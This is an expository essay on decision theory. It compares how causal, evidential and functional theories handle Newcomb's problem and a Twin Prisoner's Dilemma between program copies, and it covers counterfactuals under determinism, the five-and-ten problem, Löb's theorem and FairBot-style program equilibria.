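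In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the twin has never examined the agent. Both agents' rules come from the same source code, and an intervention on one compiled program changes neither that source code nor the other machine. The cooperating rule therefore scores 2q and the defecting rule 1 + 2q, the same scores as the corresponding actions. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that selecting a policy is not enough to produce cooperation here.

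The result depends on how the other process came to match the agent, and this can vary within Newcomb's problem too. Instead of examining the agent itself, a predictor could run an archived copy of its source code. The forecast might be just as accurate, but there would be no physical path from the agent's own circuitry to the prediction, so an agent that sets its physical policy would now take both boxes. David Lewis's observation that the best predictor may be a replica of the agent fits this version of the problem, in which an agent needs the logical reading to get the million by intervening.

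Timing also matters when a causal decision theorist rewrites its own decision theory, as a commenter describes in the LessWrong discussion of *Can you control the past*. The resulting agent, which people have called "Son-of-CDT", takes one box if the predictor examined it after the rewrite, but takes both if she made her prediction earlier, even if she correctly foresaw the result of the rewrite. The new policy can have effects only after the agent adopts it, so the agent still ignores older correlations. A copy with this history would cooperate with duplicates made from it after the rewrite but defect against a twin that separated from it before.

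One can also reach one-boxing while changing only the action. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, the participant can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. Because her choice would cause the prediction if she were the simulation, Neal concludes that CDT recommends taking one box. This reasoning doesn't give a self-interested copy in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma a reason to cooperate. The copy may not know which of the two machines it is on, but cooperating on either one lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises someone else's by 2.

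### Ignoring observations

FDT, as MacDermott and colleagues define it, also differs from CDT in that it doesn't condition on what the agent has observed, a property they call "updatelessness". Suppose that both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and that the predictor has put in the million if and only if she predicted that the agent would take one box on seeing it there. Under both EDT and CDT, an agent that sees the million and updates on it will take both boxes, since the million is certain either way. But the predictor foresees this, so such agents usually find the box empty, and their expected winnings are $11,000. An agent that picks the best rule without updating leaves the thousand behind when it sees the million, and can expect $990,010. A physical graph is enough for this result, because the predictor examined the agent's rule. Updatelessness makes no difference to the twins,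 because neither observes anything that its decision could depend on.

MacDermott and colleagues therefore classify decision theories on two axes. On the first, evidential theories condition, causal theories intervene in a physical graph, and functional theories intervene in a logical graph. On the second, updateful theories select an action in light of what the agent has observed, while updateless theories select a decision rule without updating. Combining the two axes gives six theories.

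| Theory | What the agent does | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, million visible | Twin Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Conditions on the action | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Sets the action, physical graph | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | Sets the action, logical graph | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | Conditions on the rule | One box | One box | Cooperate |
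| Updateless CDT | Sets the rule, physical graph | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | Sets the rule, logical graph | One box | One box | Cooperate |

In the column for the twins, a physical intervention gives one verdict and the other two operations both give the other. Updateful FDT shows that an agent can cooperate with its copy while updating on everything it sees. To build a graph for that theory, MacDermott and colleagues reverse the arrow between the rule and the action, so that supposing a different action implies a different rule.

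The scheme simplifies an earlier one by Scott Garrabrant, which had a third axis for whether an agent thinks of itself as a physical object or as an algorithm. MacDermott and colleagues drop this axis because it makes no difference to an evidential agent. Evidence about what the agent decides here and now is also evidence about what similar agents decide in similar situations.

They suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. It needs no logical interventions, and an agent could estimate the probabilities it uses from observation alone. The two theories seem to diverge only on problems that some philosophers consider badly defined, such as the smoking lesion, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. Cheryl's bananas has the same structure. The substitution looks harmless for a modeller concerned only with exact copies, but if the modeller also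 expects correlations like Cheryl's, it is safe only if conditioning on a decision rule doesn't bring back the mistake of avoiding bananas.

### Moving the decision earlier

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, tries to derive one-boxing from CDT using ordinary physical causes. He thinks most causal graphs of a choice have a node for the action but none for the decision to perform it. By "decision" he means the state of mind, including its beliefs and desires, that ends in an intention. The decision comes before the action and may have other effects.

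His clearest example is Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check your intention, and the payment depends only on the scan. By noon the scan is over, so you have nothing to gain by drinking. Since you can see this in advance, it seems you can't form the intention.

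Spohn answers that the scientist asked you to decide before midnight. If you do, your decision causes both the scanner's reading and your drinking. We should therefore compare the effects of the two possible decisions. Deciding to drink brings $10,000 and a few hours of illness, and deciding not to drink brings neither. At noon you carry out what you decided, because for Spohn being decided includes refusing to reconsider.

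Spohn treats Newcomb's problem in the same way. The agent's decision causes both the prediction and her taking one box, so deciding to take one box has the better effects. Ellery Eells had earlier drawn a graph in which an unknown factor causes both the prediction and the decision. In that graph, an agent who knows her own state of mind learns nothing more about the prediction from her action, and she should take both boxes. Spohn accepts this verdict for Eells's graph, but he thinks the decision itself may be the common cause.

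Two versions of the smoker's case illustrate the difference. If a gene causes both the desire to smoke and lung cancer, Spohn says that someone with the desire should smoke, because abstaining won't remove the gene. If the desire itself causes cancer by a route that doesn't involve smoking, it is better not to have the desire, and so not to smoke. Spohn can therefore reject EDT's general reliance on correlations while accepting those whose common cause is the agent's own decision.

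In Newcomb's problem, the agent may hear about the boxes only after the predictor has filled them. Spohn suggests that she may have been committed to one-boxing all along without having thought about it, much as most people believed there are no polar bears in Africa before anyone asked them. He concedes that this "may be the weak part" of his account.

### Does this work for a twin?

This copy's decision causes its own move but has no effect on the other machine. The shared program causes both copies' decisions, just as Eells's unknown factor causes both the agent's decision and the prediction. If we set this copy's decision and leave the program alone, the other copy still cooperates with probability q, and defecting scores 1 more than cooperating. So by Spohn's own standard, the agent should defect if we use the ordinary physical graph of the twins.

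Spohn had already tried to avoid this result in his 2003 paper on dependency equilibria. His players, Ann and Bob, each have a decision node, and he joins the two nodes with a double arrow. He explains that the decisions take time, so each can influence the other while the players are making up their minds. He grants that without the double arrow "joint defection would ensue as the only rational solution". But he thinks the players should regard their decisions as entangled even if they can't communicate, because each can maximise expected utility by cooperating only if they regard them this way.

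For two unconnected machines, the double arrow represents an influence that doesn't exist, and the advantage of believing in that influence isn't evidence for it. We could reinterpret the arrow as a trace of the shared program, as Spohn does with other arrows that remain when a modeller deletes a common cause. But restoring the program then gives the ordinary graph again, in which setting one decision doesn't change the other.

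Spohn's approach works for some copies. Suppose a single program considers the game, decides how to play and stores its decision, and the technician duplicates it only afterwards. Both copies then carry out the stored decision. The original decision physically causes both moves, so deciding to cooperate gives each copy 2 and deciding to defect gives each copy 1. CDT recommends cooperation if the agent evaluates that early decision by what either resulting copy will receive. The copies in the running example are different, because each receives the description of the game and works out its answer after installation. Before then, the program had only a disposition to decide in a certain way, and Spohn would have to count that disposition as a decision the agent had already made.

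### Changing one's mind

Neal rejects Spohn's claim that the decision came before the prediction even if the agent had never considered the question. He objects that this seems to contradict the common-sense idea that people can change their minds. In his statement of Newcomb's problem, the participant has ample time to think, with pencil and paper, after the predictor has filled the boxes. She may have thought about the problem before, but she is free to reconsider and change her conclusion. Neal means "free" in the ordinary sense, which doesn't require her choice to be undetermined.

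Spohn admitted in 2003 that someone standing in front of the boxes may reopen the issue and take both. His later paper offers a reply of sorts, which is that an outside observer can say a person decided twice, but a person who expects to make a second decision is admitting that the first was not really a decision. So when the agent first sees the boxes, whether she has already decided depends on whether she is about to reconsider, and she may have no way to know that except by thinking further. If she does reconsider and changes her mind, the decision that produced her action came too late to influence the prediction. Neal's objection therefore seems right for agents who reconsider, though it doesn't affect someone who decided early and sticks to it.

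Exact copies stay alike when they reconsider. If one leans towards cooperating, then thinks again and defects, the other does the same. But each copy's change of mind is a separate physical event that affects only its own machine, so it can't influence both copies' actions, as Spohn needs an early decision to do. FDT needs no early decision, because the computation's output already reflects any change of mind and is the same on both machines, no matter when each runs it.

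## Supposing a different action when physics fixes it

CDT's physical counterfactual supposes that this machine acted differently, but it is hard to see how a deterministic machine could have done so. If both copies defected, the program, the input and the laws of physics together guaranteed that they would. This copy could have cooperated only if something earlier had been different or a law had failed.

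### Two places to make the change

Just before it acts, each machine holds its answer in a register, a small store inside the processor, as a 1 for cooperating or a 0 for defecting. The next instruction outputs this value. We could suppose that one machine's register held a 1 at that moment instead of a 0. The register has no connection to the other machine, so that machine still defects.

We could also suppose an earlier change, to the master disk from which the technician installed both machines. If that disk had held a program that cooperates on this input, both machines would have cooperated. The table gives this copy's payoffs.

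| | Both copies in fact defect | Both copies in fact cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Actual payoff | 1 | 2 |
| Payoff if this register had held the other value | 0 | 3 |
| Payoff if the master disk had held the other program | 2 | 1 |

If we change the register, defecting is better by 1, whatever the copies actually do. If we change the disk, cooperating is better by 1. Both are changes to physical objects, so calling a counterfactual "physical" doesn't tell us which change to make. CDT holds fixed whatever the action doesn't cause, which favours changing the register, because the disk is a cause of the action, not an effect.

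The result depends on whether the change comes before or after the two machines' histories separate. Changing this machine's own disk after installation has the same result as changing its register. Changing what the programmer typed has the same result as changing the master disk.

Even the change to the register needs some explanation, because the processor reached 0 through a series of steps that each followed from the last by physical law. To suppose a 1 there instead, we can either suppose that the laws failed for an instant in this one circuit, or keep the laws and suppose a different earlier state of the universe that leads to a 1.

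### A small miracle or a different past

Philosophers often analyse counterfactuals using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have gone. "If A had happened, C would have happened" is true if C happens in the worlds most like ours in which A happens. On David Lewis's account, these worlds match actual history until shortly before A. Then a small local "miracle", an event that breaks one of the actual world's laws, brings A about, and afterwards everything follows those laws again. Ahmed (2010), in *Causal Decision Theory is false*, gives the example of Richard Nixon not pressing a button on his washing machine. In the nearest worlds where he does press it, perhaps a single neuron fires that didn't fire in ours.

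The alternative is a backtracking counterfactual, which implies that something earlier would have been different. *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (Gallow, 2022) gives the example of a woman standing on a high roof with no safety net below. A bystander can truly say that if she jumped, she would die. The woman can truly reply that she has no death wish, so if she jumped, there would be a net. Both can be right because the bystander holds fixed the missing net, while the woman holds fixed her wish to live. The philosopher Cian Dorr thinks that in a deterministic world, ordinary counterfactuals backtrack all the way to the beginning of the universe, although the differences in the past may be microscopic.

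For the twins, Lewis's account gives the same result as changing the register. The miracle happens inside this machine just before its output, and the other machine carries on as before. Neither Lewis's account nor Dorr's implies that backtracking gives the same result as changing the master disk. A lawful history could differ from ours all the way back, but only in the paths of a few particles, one of which hits this machine's register at the right moment. The other copy still defects in that history. To make both copies cooperate, we would also have to count a history with a different program as closer to ours than a history with a stray particle.

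### A bet on the past

Ahmed's case against CDT concerns an agent, Suzie, who believes that the world is deterministic and that she is still free to choose. She can raise or lower her hand, and either action counts as accepting a bet on P, the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she now lowers her hand.

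| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | $10 | −$1 |
| Lower hand | $1 | −$10 |

Nothing Suzie does can affect the distant past, so CDT uses the same probability p for P in both rows:

value of raising = 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

value of lowering = p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Raising is better by $9 for every value of p. But Suzie is certain of determinism, so she knows that P is true if she lowers her hand and false if she raises it. She is therefore certain to lose $1 if she raises her hand and to win $1 if she lowers it. CDT recommends raising it despite the certain loss, while EDT recommends lowering it.

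The table has the same form as the twins' payoff table. Raising corresponds to defecting, since it does better in each column by a fixed amount. Only two of the four cells are possible outcomes, but Ahmed argues that Suzie can't simply delete the other two if she follows causal decision theory (CDT). Before choosing, she gives P some probability above zero, and CDT uses that probability to weight the $10 she would get for raising her hand if P were true.

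She doesn't have to believe in strict determinism. Suppose the laws make it only 80% likely that her act will match the state of the past, and that the payoffs are now $3 and −$1 for raising and $1 and −$3 for lowering. Raising is still better by $2 in each column, but on average raisers lose 20 cents and lowerers gain 20 cents.

Ahmed grants that Suzie's case resembles Newcomb's problem with a predictor who never errs. He thinks her case is more damaging, because many philosophers defend taking both boxes, whereas everyone he asked about Suzie wanted her to lower her hand. It is also far more reasonable to believe in determinism than in an infallible predictor.

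Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, has a weak intuition the opposite way. He sees P as a prediction that Suzie can't alter, so raising her hand seems better to him, just as taking both boxes does. He also suspects that the wording of the bet influences people. If P meant that the past *causes* her to lower her hand, she could make P false by raising it, and under CDT she should lower it. The same is true if the bookmaker settles the bet by watching her hand, because the payoff then depends on her hand, not the past.

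The point about settling the bet also applies to the twins. If the technician read only this machine's output, assumed the other machine's output was the same, and paid accordingly, cooperating would cause a payoff of 2 and CDT would recommend it.

### A bet on the laws

Schwarz finds Ahmed's other case more troubling. An agent has strong evidence for a deterministic theory L and must either affirm or deny it. She only wants to say something true. It seems obvious that she should affirm L, but CDT combined with Lewis's small miracles recommends denying it.

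Suppose she is 90% confident in L, and thinks that if L is false, some past event has already broken it. Let a be the probability that she will affirm L if it is true. If L is true and she affirms it, she speaks truly. But had she denied it, a miracle would have broken L, and her denial would have been true as well. If L is true and she denies it, she speaks falsely. Had she affirmed it, a miracle would again have broken L, and her affirmation would have been false too. So affirming and denying score the same if L is true, and only denying scores anything if L is false:

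value of affirming = 0.9a

value of denying = 0.9a + 0.1

Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, proves more generally that denying never scores less than affirming on this account.

Backtracking fixes both of Ahmed's cases. If we keep the laws, affirming L scores 0.9 and denying it 0.1. If we suppose that Suzie raises her hand, we also suppose a past that makes P false, so raising scores −1 and lowering scores 1. But Kment gives a new bet with the same payoffs, in which P is the proposition that the laws of nature, applied to yesterday's *actual* state of the world, determine that she lowers her hand. Supposing a different past changes neither the laws nor yesterday's actual state, so P keeps its probability p whichever act she supposes. The values are again 11p − 1 for raising and 11p − 10 for lowering, and CDT again recommends the certain loss.

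Schwarz also objects that backtracking credits an act with good things the act doesn't cause. Even if the past would have been better had Suzie lowered her hand, lowering it would have caused nothing good. A causal decision theorist can say the same about the master disk. A different disk would have made both copies cooperate, but this copy's cooperating wouldn't have made the other cooperate.

In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) proves that the difficulty extends beyond these accounts of counterfactuals to every theory that values an option by supposing it and averaging over what is then likely, including EDT and the best-known versions of CDT. In his first case, an agent can raise her hand to affirm a deterministic theory or keep it down to deny it. In his second, she badly wants the state of the world in 1900 to have been a "raising" state, which is one that, under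 that theory, leads to her raising her hand now. She also slightly prefers to keep her hand down. A causal decision theorist would like her to affirm the theory in the first case and to keep her hand down in the second, since she can't affect 1900.

Let a be the probability that the theory is true, supposing she raises her hand. Let d be the probability that 1900 was in a raising state, supposing she keeps her hand down. The proof has two steps:

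- If 1900 was in a raising state and her hand stays down, the theory is false. So if she keeps her hand down, the theory is false with a probability of at least d. Affirming is better only if a is greater than d.
- If she raises her hand and the theory is true, 1900 was in a raising state. So if she raises her hand, she gets the past she wants with a probability of at least a. Keeping it down is better, however slight her preference for doing so, only if a is no greater than d.

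No supposition can meet both requirements, so a causal decision theorist must give up one of the two verdicts or this way of valuing options. Fusco defends CDT by rejecting the proof's assumption that a causal decision theorist must handle both problems by counterfactual supposition from the same starting probabilities.

### Gallow: keeping both the past and the laws

In *Decision-making under determinism*, Schwarz traces the problem to the principle that CDT holds fixed whatever you can't control. This seems harmless when applied to a twin. Raising your arm may be evidence that your twin raised theirs in a similar situation yesterday, but you have no control over what your twin did, so CDT holds it fixed. You have no control over the distant past or the laws of nature either, so CDT should hold those fixed too. But in a deterministic world, the past and the laws together determine what you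 do, so we can't hold both fixed while varying your action.

Gallow thinks we can hold each of them fixed, provided we don't combine them. He begins with four plausible claims that can't all be true in a deterministic world:

- If you had chosen differently, no law would have been broken.
- If you had chosen differently, the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same.
- If you had chosen differently, something would have been different.
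- If two things would have been true had you chosen differently, whatever follows from them would have been true as well.

Lewis gives up the first claim and Dorr the second. Gallow gives up the fourth.

Gallow evaluates counterfactuals using the kind of equations that underlie a causal graph. Suppose an agent is certain that there are no miracles and must choose between two bets. Bet A pays $10 if there is no miracle and nothing if there is one. Bet B pays $1 if there is no miracle and $11 if there is. On Lewis's account, an agent who takes A and wins $10 would have won $11 with B, and an agent who takes B and wins $1 would have won nothing with A. CDT therefore recommends B. Gallow's model has variables for the bet, the miracle and the winnings. Changing the bet leaves the miracle variable at "none", so A is worth $10 and B $1. Gallow treats bets on the initial conditions the same way,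 using a separate model.

Gallow acknowledges that anyone can write down a model that gives the answer they want, so he tests whether a model is correct by asking whether its equations still hold in nearby possibilities when we vary the causes they list. These possibilities include slightly different ways of making the *same* choice. If we reach them through miracles, the agent takes her actual bet both in the actual world, which has no miracle, and in nearby worlds that have one. Her choice of bet therefore doesn't determine whether there is a miracle.

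A correct model can't contain the choice, the miracle and the initial conditions together, because its variables must be able to take any combination of values. If the initial conditions stay the same and no law is broken, the choice can't change. Gallow's theory therefore doesn't determine whether the past would have been the same *and* the laws unbroken had the agent chosen differently. He isn't sure what an agent should do if offered a bet on that conjunction, or even that the conjunction is outside her control. In an example he borrows, you have a coin that you could flip but don't. You can't control whether it lands heads, and you can't control whether it lands tails, but you can control whether it lands neither.

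In Gallow's own bet on the past, the agent is certain what the initial conditions were, but Suzie isn't certain whether P is true. If we hold the past fixed for her, the values are still 11p − 1 and 11p − 10. Gallow doesn't work through her version, and it isn't clear that his way of combining CDT with a fixed past would keep her from taking the losing bet.

He doesn't discuss copies either, but he says that common causes make no difference to counterfactuals of this kind. This suggests that, in a model with the two moves and the payoff, changing this copy's move leaves the other's unchanged, so a defector would have got 0 by cooperating. We couldn't add a variable for whether both machines ran the same program correctly on the same input, because that would rule out different moves. So the theory would imply that the other copy would still have defected, but not whether it would have defected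 *and* both machines would have run correctly.

### Kment: letting determinism decide between EDT and CDT

Kment instead changes the decision rule. He calls a fact "unaffected" if the agent's decision doesn't cause it, as with the laws and the past. He thinks an agent should evaluate each option on the assumption that it is compatible with all the unaffected facts, whatever they are, and never by imagining that a fact she knows to be unaffected is different. If raising her hand is compatible with the actual past and laws, P is false and Suzie loses $1. If lowering it is compatible, P is true and she gets $1, so she should lower her hand.

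This rule agrees with EDT when the agent is certain that the unaffected facts determine her action, and with CDT when she is certain that they don't. If she is unsure, the value of an option is a weighted average:

value = w × (EDT's value if they determine the action) + (1 − w) × (CDT's value if they don't)

The weight w is the probability that the unaffected facts determine the action, given that they are compatible with this option.

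Kment doesn't apply the rule to copies, but we can. A copy that is certain that determinism is true and that both machines run the same program without fault should cooperate, because cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1. If it is certain that its action is not determined, and thinks the other copy is equally likely to cooperate or defect, it should defect, because cooperating is worth 1 and defecting is worth 2.

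Suppose the copy gives determinism a probability of δ and thinks it is equally likely to make either move. If determinism is true, each move has a 1/2 chance of being compatible with the unaffected facts. If determinism is false, both moves are compatible with them. So w is (δ/2) ÷ (1 − δ/2), cooperating is worth 1 + w, and defecting is worth 2 − w. The copy should cooperate if δ is more than 2/3.

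It seems odd that a copy's decision should depend on its confidence in determinism. Kment considers a similar objection about Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is 99% reliable and the agent thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty. If she is certain that the past and the laws determine her choice, the expected value of taking one box is $990,000 and that of taking both is $11,000. If she is certain that they make one choice 99.99% likely without determining it, the expected values are $500,000 and $501,000.

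Kment replies that the jump follows from evaluating each option on the assumption that it is possible. Under determinism, the agent can infer from that assumption what she will do, and so what the predictor probably did. Without determinism, both options are possible anyway, so she can infer nothing from it. This explains the jump, but the result for computers is still hard to accept. Real hardware has a tiny error rate. If a copy came to believe that these errors were truly random rather than the product of hidden causes, Kment's rule would require it to defect instead of cooperate, even though almost every pair of machines would still match.

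### Counterfactuals as altered models

To defend CDT, *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, by Timothy Luke Williamson and Alexander Sandgren, suggests adding impossible worlds to the standard account of counterfactuals. In these worlds, the past and the laws are exactly as they are in ours, but the agent acts differently. For the twins, this would mean that both machines run the same program correctly on the same input, yet one cooperates and the other defects.

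In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Chris_Leong (2019) thinks CDT has always used inconsistent worlds. Leong treats counterfactuals as part of our models of the world, not of the world itself, where an agent described in full physical detail can make only one decision. A "raw" counterfactual is a different model that is consistent throughout, while a "decision" counterfactual is produced by intervening on a causal model at the moment of choice. In a decision counterfactual for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent is the kind of person who defects right up to the decision and then "magically" cooperates.

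Decision counterfactuals are useful because working out a whole consistent history would take too much effort and usually give the same answer. The shortcut fails when a consistent history would have to change something else that affects the payoffs. In Newcomb's problem, a different choice requires a different earlier self, and so a different prediction. Leong makes a related complaint about logical counterfactuals, which suppose that a function returns a value it doesn't.

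The remedy is to compare only consistent models. If just one model fits what we know, we first forget enough about the agent that more than one fits. Leong does this for the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where one-boxing wins. For the twins, we forget which program the machines run but remember that both run the same one. Two models remain, one in which both copies cooperate and get 2 and one in which both defect and get 1.

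A causal decision theorist can object that changing the register needn't be inconsistent. A world in which a stray particle hits this machine and not the other is consistent if we drop the assumption that both machines ran correctly. We could reach that world by Leong's method if we forgot this assumption and remembered that the other copy defects, so consistency doesn't determine what to forget.

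Leong comes close to this point with a game in which two people each choose A or B. A player might learn either that the other will choose A or that both will make the same choice. Both statements can be true of the same game, but only someone who knows the second has reason to treat the choices as linked. Likewise, if both copies defect, we could truthfully tell one of them "the other copy will defect" or "the other copy will do whatever you do". If it hears only the first statement, it will calculate that cooperating gets 0 and defecting gets 1, but if it hears only the second, it will calculate that cooperating gets 2 and defecting gets 1. A copy that hears both can deduce that it will defect, so only one model fits what it knows and it has no alternative to compare. It has to set aside one of the two statements before it can weigh its options, and its answer depends on which one it sets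 aside.

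## Supposing a different output from known code

A copy that can read its own source code can trace the program step by step and find that it outputs "defect" on this input. If it then considers what would happen if the program output "cooperate", it is supposing something that cannot be true, because what a program outputs when it runs correctly on a given input is a mathematical fact. A stray particle, however, could change one machine's register without any logical contradiction.

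### What follows from a contradiction

In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement, which logicians call the principle of explosion. Suppose the program outputs "defect" and also that it doesn't. The first claim implies that either the program outputs "defect" or each copy gets 1,000. The second claim rules out the first option, so each copy gets 1,000. The same steps show that each copy gets 0.

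Logicians write "if P then Q" as P → Q, and they count it as true whenever P is false. So once a copy has proved that it will defect, it can also prove "if I cooperate, I get x" for any x.

Soares and Fallenstein show how this can mislead a version of updateless decision theory (UDT), a close relative of FDT that Wei Dai proposed in 2009. This version searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and returns the first policy that provably leads to the outcome it is considering. Suppose we use it to find the best policy for a one-line program that always returns "Low", where returning High would score 3, Med 2 and Low 1. Peano arithmetic proves that the program doesn't return Med, and therefore also proves that if it returns Med, it scores 3. If the procedure happens to check Med first, it recommends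 Med.

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, finds the same difficulty in how mathematicians reason. They often suppose something impossible, such as that there is a largest prime, and accept whatever follows, including a contradiction. If FDT's suppositions work like this, supposing that FDT recommends two-boxing implies that the opaque box is empty, that it holds a million dollars, and that it holds a round square.

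### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can still run into this even if it never works out its own action before it chooses, as the five-and-ten problem shows. In that problem, an agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money, so it should take the ten. *Embedded Agency* describes a reasonable-looking program that takes the five.

The agent knows its own source code and that of its universe. Let A be the amount it takes and U the amount it ends up with. The universe returns whatever the agent takes, so U = A. The agent spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the following form, where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10:

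(A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y)

If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. A long enough search finds such a proof, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. This is surprising, since the five is worth 5 and the ten is worth 10.

Löb's theorem applies to any formal system that includes Peano arithmetic. In words, if the system can prove that P is true if P is provable, then it can prove P. In symbols, with □P for "P is provable in the system" and ⊢ for "the system proves":

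if ⊢ □P → P, then ⊢ P

This is surprising because □P → P looks like a harmless statement of trust in the system. The proof uses a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". If S is provable, then so is "if S is provable, then P". The system can check the proof of S, so it can also prove that S is provable, and therefore P is provable. We have assumed that P is true if it is provable, so if S is provable, P is true. This is what S states, so we have proved S. Since S is provable, P follows.

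For the agent, let P be the statement (A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0). The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. The agent's search finds a proof of P. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the five, so A = 5.
3. The universe returns what the agent takes, so U = 5. The first half of P is true.
4. Since A = 5, it is false that A = 10. The second half of P is an if-statement whose first part is false, so it is true as well.
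5. Both halves of P are true. Lines 1 to 4 have therefore proved □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

The forum post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* gives a similar list and questions whether the argument is valid. The argument is valid, and P is even true. "If the agent takes the ten, it gets nothing" is true because the agent doesn't take the ten. The agent can also prove the more sensible statement that taking the ten yields 10, but that doesn't stop its search. The two statements about the ten are compatible, and together they imply that the agent won't take it. *Embedded Agency* calls this kind of proof spurious. A longer search doesn't help, since it makes the agent more likely to find the spurious proof.

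*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* attributes the problem to the agent's instructions, which amount to "if I can prove I will take $5, then I'll take $5", even though proving that you will do something is not a reason to do it.

A copy in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma can make the same mistake. Suppose it looks for a proof that it gets more by defecting than by cooperating, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. Let P now be the statement that it gets 1 if it defects and 0 if it cooperates. If P is provable, the copy finds the proof and defects. Its twin does the same, so the copy gets 1, and the claim about cooperating is true because the copy doesn't cooperate. P is therefore true if it is provable, so by Löb's theorem it is provable, and both copies defect. CDT also gives a copy 0 for cooperating when its twin defects, but this is a coincidence, since the proof would work just as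 well with −100 in place of 0.

The agent with the two bills favours the five only because it acts on a proof that the five is better and takes the ten by default. We could instead have it search proofs from shortest to longest and act on the first one it finds about both bills. It would then take the ten, because the sensible proof is very short. But *Embedded Agency* points out that spurious proofs can be short too. If we replace the universe with one that does the same thing in a more complicated way, the sensible proof gets longer but the spurious one hardly does, and the agent may find the spurious one first.

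### Programs that prove each other's cooperation

The spurious proof succeeds because finding it causes the agent to take the action that makes its conclusion true. A programmer can use the same loop to produce an action worth taking.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a one-shot game in which each player submits a program, and each program can read the other's source code before it moves. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. The simplest cooperative example is a pair of CliqueBots. CliqueBot cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two CliqueBots get 2 each. A player who submits any other program against CliqueBot gets at most 1, because CliqueBot defects.

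CliqueBot is fragile. Critch notes that adding a comment to one of two CliqueBots makes them defect against each other. A more tolerant program might simulate its opponent and copy its move, but two such programs would simulate each other forever.

Barasz and colleagues instead use FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it and defects otherwise. If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. FairBot cooperates when it plays itself, although mutual defection also looks consistent. To see why, let P be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If P is provable, FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so □P → P is provable, and P follows by Löb's theorem.

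The argument doesn't need the two programs to be identical. Let F be "the first FairBot cooperates" and G "the second FairBot cooperates", where different people may have written the two in different programming languages:

1. □F → G and □G → F, because each cooperates if it can prove that the other does.
2. So if □F and □G are both true, F and G are both true.
3. If "F and G" is provable, then so is each half: □(F and G) → (□F and □G).
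4. From lines 2 and 3, □(F and G) → (F and G).
5. By Löb's theorem, F and G.

Barasz and colleagues say that FairBot's need for a proof before it cooperates breaks the tie between cooperating and defecting. If a program instead defects when it can prove that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates, the same argument shows that two such programs defect. So Löb's theorem leads to whichever action the programmer made depend on finding a proof, whether that is cooperating or defecting.

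FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 2 when it could have gotten 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues fix this with PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It looks for the second proof in a stronger system, Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot defects against the program that always defects because it can't prove that the program cooperates, and showing that no such proof exists requires the extra axiom. Without that axiom, PrudentBot would not cooperate with itself.

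These results assume unlimited time to search for proofs. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves a version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited memory and speed, and such programs can also cooperate in this way. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives the FairBot equilibrium by checking separately that two FairBots cooperate and that neither player gains by switching to another program.

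FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It doesn't work out what would happen if it made the other move, although Barasz and colleagues think that provability gives agents "a genuine framework for counterfactual reasoning". FairBot's success also doesn't settle what a copy in the running example should do. In program equilibrium, each program reads the other's text, so a player's choice of program physically affects the other program's move. A causal decision theorist can therefore have an ordinary reason to submit FairBot and still hold that a copy should defect against a twin that its move doesn't affect.

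### Blocking the spurious proofs

An agent that does compare its actions needs some protection from spurious proofs. In one proposal, the agent first looks for a proof that it *won't* take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action immediately. People call this "playing chicken with the universe", or the chicken rule.

The rule breaks the argument about the two bills at line 2. If the agent could prove P, it could combine P with the proof that the ten yields 10 and conclude that it won't take the ten. The rule would then make it take the ten. So if the formal system proves only truths, it contains no proof that the agent won't take the ten, and therefore no proof of P. In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen finds that this rule is the only way to guarantee the best choice for one class of simple agents, which search for proofs in a known order.

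One drawback is the computation required. To be sure of excluding every such proof, the agent would need an oracle that can tell when no proof exists, and no computer has one. An agent with a limited search has to search further for these proofs than for proofs about payoffs.

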